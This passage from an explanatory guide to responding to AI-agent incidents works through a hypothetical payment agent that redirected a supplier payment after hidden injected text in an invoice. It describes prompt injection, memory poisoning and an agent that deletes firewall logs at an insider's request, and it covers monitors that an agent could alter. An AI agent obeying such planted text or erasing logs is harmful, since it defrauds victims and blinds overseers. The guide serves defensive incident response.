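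A phone call to Marlow Plastics would fix this, since the supplier could confirm that it had sent the notice. Running the replay again would repeat the mistake. Where possible, the next piece of evidence should come from a source that would not be wrong for the same reason as the last one.

The result also depends on the starting ratio of attacks to other incidents. According to Brennen, 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. That is one attack for every 19 other incidents. Using this ratio instead of the example's one for every 63 would raise the 96% to about 99%. However, most of those incidents predate AI agents, and attacks may be less likely than accidents to become public. A company's own past cases would be a better guide if it has investigated enough of them.

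### Remedies by cause

| Cause | Remedy | Cost of treating it as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Quarantine the document, search for similar ones, and stop outside text from triggering the action without approval | Treated as the model's own choice: new instructions may not stop the next poisoned invoice, and nobody looks for the thief |
| Poisoned memory | Restore notes from before the attack, and find out how the false one got there | Treated as injected text: the company deletes the invoice, but the note redirects the next payment |
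| Stolen credential | Cancel it, issue a new one, and check everything the thief could reach | Treated as a software bug: programmers search the code while the thief still has access |
| Altered configuration | Restore the last reviewed version, and find out who changed it | Treated as the model's own choice: the company replaces the model, and the new one follows the same bad instruction |
| Software bug | Fix and test the code, and correct other records it affected | Treated as an attack: the company investigates an honest supplier while the bug continues |
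| The model's own choice | Narrow its permissions, require approval, and test it on similar cases | Treated as a stolen credential: the agent gets new credentials and makes the same choice again |

Mistaking an attack for a malfunction leaves an adversary free to try again. The opposite mistake wastes investigators' time and may harm an innocent supplier, while the fault continues. Neither mistake is always worse. A bug that affects every tenth invoice could cost far more than a theft that has already ended.

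When responders are unsure of the cause, they can begin with remedies that work for several causes. Requiring staff to phone a supplier before its bank details change, and enforcing this with software outside the agent, should stop an injection, a poisoned note, a faulty search result or a bad choice by the model from changing the record. Replacing credentials deals with their theft, and restoring the reviewed configuration undoes tampering with the settings. The company could do all three on the first day, once it has its copies.

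If the trouble then stops, nobody will know which remedy stopped it. Responders can find out in a sandbox by restoring the original state and applying one remedy at a time. This is worth doing even if the agent is working normally again, because the cause determines whom the company needs to warn and where else to look.

### Before the agent restarts

A repair can leave the cause in place. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet again after the company had rebuilt its package server.

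The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before a system returns to service. The system should then be restored in phases, with leaders' approval at the main stages and closer monitoring throughout. For the payment agent, responders would replay the original invoice with the remedy in place. Twenty replays without an update would not be enough, because the true update rate could still be about 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, responders would need about 300 replays without one.

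They should also test variations, such as a differently worded forgery, an outdated template and a supplier with a similar name. A filter that blocks only the original white line would pass the first test but miss the thief's next attempt.

Before restoring any permissions, the company should check that:

- the instructions, tool descriptions and settings match the versions that staff reviewed
- every saved note has a known origin
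- the old credentials no longer work
- every bank account the agent changed since the earliest possible start of the incident is correct
- the gateway records the agent's calls, and an alert reaches a person

Changes to suppliers' bank details are easy to overlook. If the agent changed five suppliers' account numbers before anyone noticed, it would still pay the thief after being repaired, because it would look up the wrong numbers.

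The agent also needs a new baseline, because the repair has changed how it works. At 10,000 invoices a year, collecting 1,000 live cases would take more than five weeks. The company can start sooner by using its nightly tests on invented invoices, which would produce 1,000 runs in two nights. Invented invoices are less varied than real ones, so this baseline will be rough, and staff should approve every payment until the baseline includes enough live runs.

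If nobody finds the cause, the company could restart the agent with permanently reduced permissions, so that it prepares payments and a person approves them. The May 2026 guidance supports giving agents more independence in stages and withdrawing it after failures. It also makes the stricter recommendation that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would have ruled out letting an agent edit suppliers' bank details.

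### What official guidance recommends

NIST, NSA and CISA's October 2026 guidance has ten voluntary practices. The examples in the last column apply them to the payment agent.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Send all tool calls through a gateway, and rehearse a week without the agent |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Flag changes to bank details, and plant test errors to see whether alerts arrive |
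| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Copy the context and memory, and withdraw permissions |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replay the invoice with the fix in place |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell Marlow Paper, the authorities and other companies |

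Evidence comes before shutdown in this list, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the response stage as collecting evidence and "then" shutting activity down. But the agencies tell organisations to consult the practices continuously throughout an incident, so the numbering need not be a strict sequence. Letting the payment agent keep paying invoices while somebody analyses the evidence would be a mistake.

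To prepare, the agencies recommend a written policy with planned responses to particular scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. They also call for ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. Johnson reports that the guidance encourages "shut down policies" and encourages executives, once they know the risks, to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. An executive who first hears about the agent during an incident would struggle to make that decision well.

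Johnson reports that the agencies recommend outside monitoring tools and warn against relying solely on other AI systems to watch and restrain a model. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely on AI for nearly all of this work because there is too much data for people to read. Securing the monitors also matters for diagnosis, because a monitor that an agent can alter no longer provides an independent record.

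The May 2026 agency guidance is more specific about evidence. It recommends using several independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs, denying agents write access to logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs. In one of its scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

In another scenario, close to the Marlow Paper case, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The agencies' general advice, quoted by the AI company TinyFish, is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices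 mature. Reversibility is especially useful when the cause is unknown, because an organisation can undo a wrong change to bank details without knowing who or what made it.

The October guidance builds on SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guide to incident response. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the guide's main functions as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, with lessons from each incident used to improve preparation. NIST, NSA and CISA quote the guide's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes a violation of security policies and does not require an attacker. The payment agent's company could therefore open an incident on the first day under its ordinary cybersecurity plan. It would need to know the cause only to decide whether this was also a control incident.

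An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". The payment prompted by the white line in the invoice would fit that description, since nobody at the company intended it, but the guidance itself excludes prompt injection. A company that relied on the press release could misclassify an attack as a control incident.

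### Whom to tell, and when

Companies may have to report an incident before they know its cause. The Coalition for Secure AI lists several sets of rules with strict reporting deadlines, including the EU's NIS2 directive for critical infrastructure, DORA for financial institutions and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for personal data. Every US state also has its own breach notification law, so companies need legal advice about which rules apply.

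Under the GDPR, the duty to report a personal data breach does not depend on whether there was an attacker. The regulation defines such a breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. In general, an organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the unexplained request at the gateway copied the full list of suppliers, which includes self-employed people in the EU, the company might have to report it within that time, whether an attacker or a bug made the request.

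The first report should therefore keep what happened separate from why. The company can state that its agent changed a supplier's account details at 10:42 on Tuesday and sent £18,400 to the new account, and that it is still investigating the cause. If it writes "the AI made an error" and later finds the white line, it will have to correct the record, and other companies may have missed a useful warning in the meantime.

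NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notification of a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A similar distinction would help here, because other companies could search their inboxes for the account number long before anyone has classified the incident.

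Parnes (2026), in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves the people and organisations that agents harm dangerously exposed. The guidance does include coordinating with affected parties among its ten practices, and the agencies recommend that organisations set up channels for reports from outsiders. But they wrote it mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and all ten practices are voluntary. A victim that doesn't know an agent was involved can't use a reporting channel, and may have to wait for the agent's operator to get in touch, as the Philadelphia police did.

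Marlow Paper depends on its customer in the same way. It knows that a payment is missing, but only the customer has the invoice with the white line. If the thief got into Marlow Paper's email to send that invoice, its other customers may have received the same line. The payment agent's company should send Marlow Paper a copy of the email straight away, even if it still suspects its own search tool.
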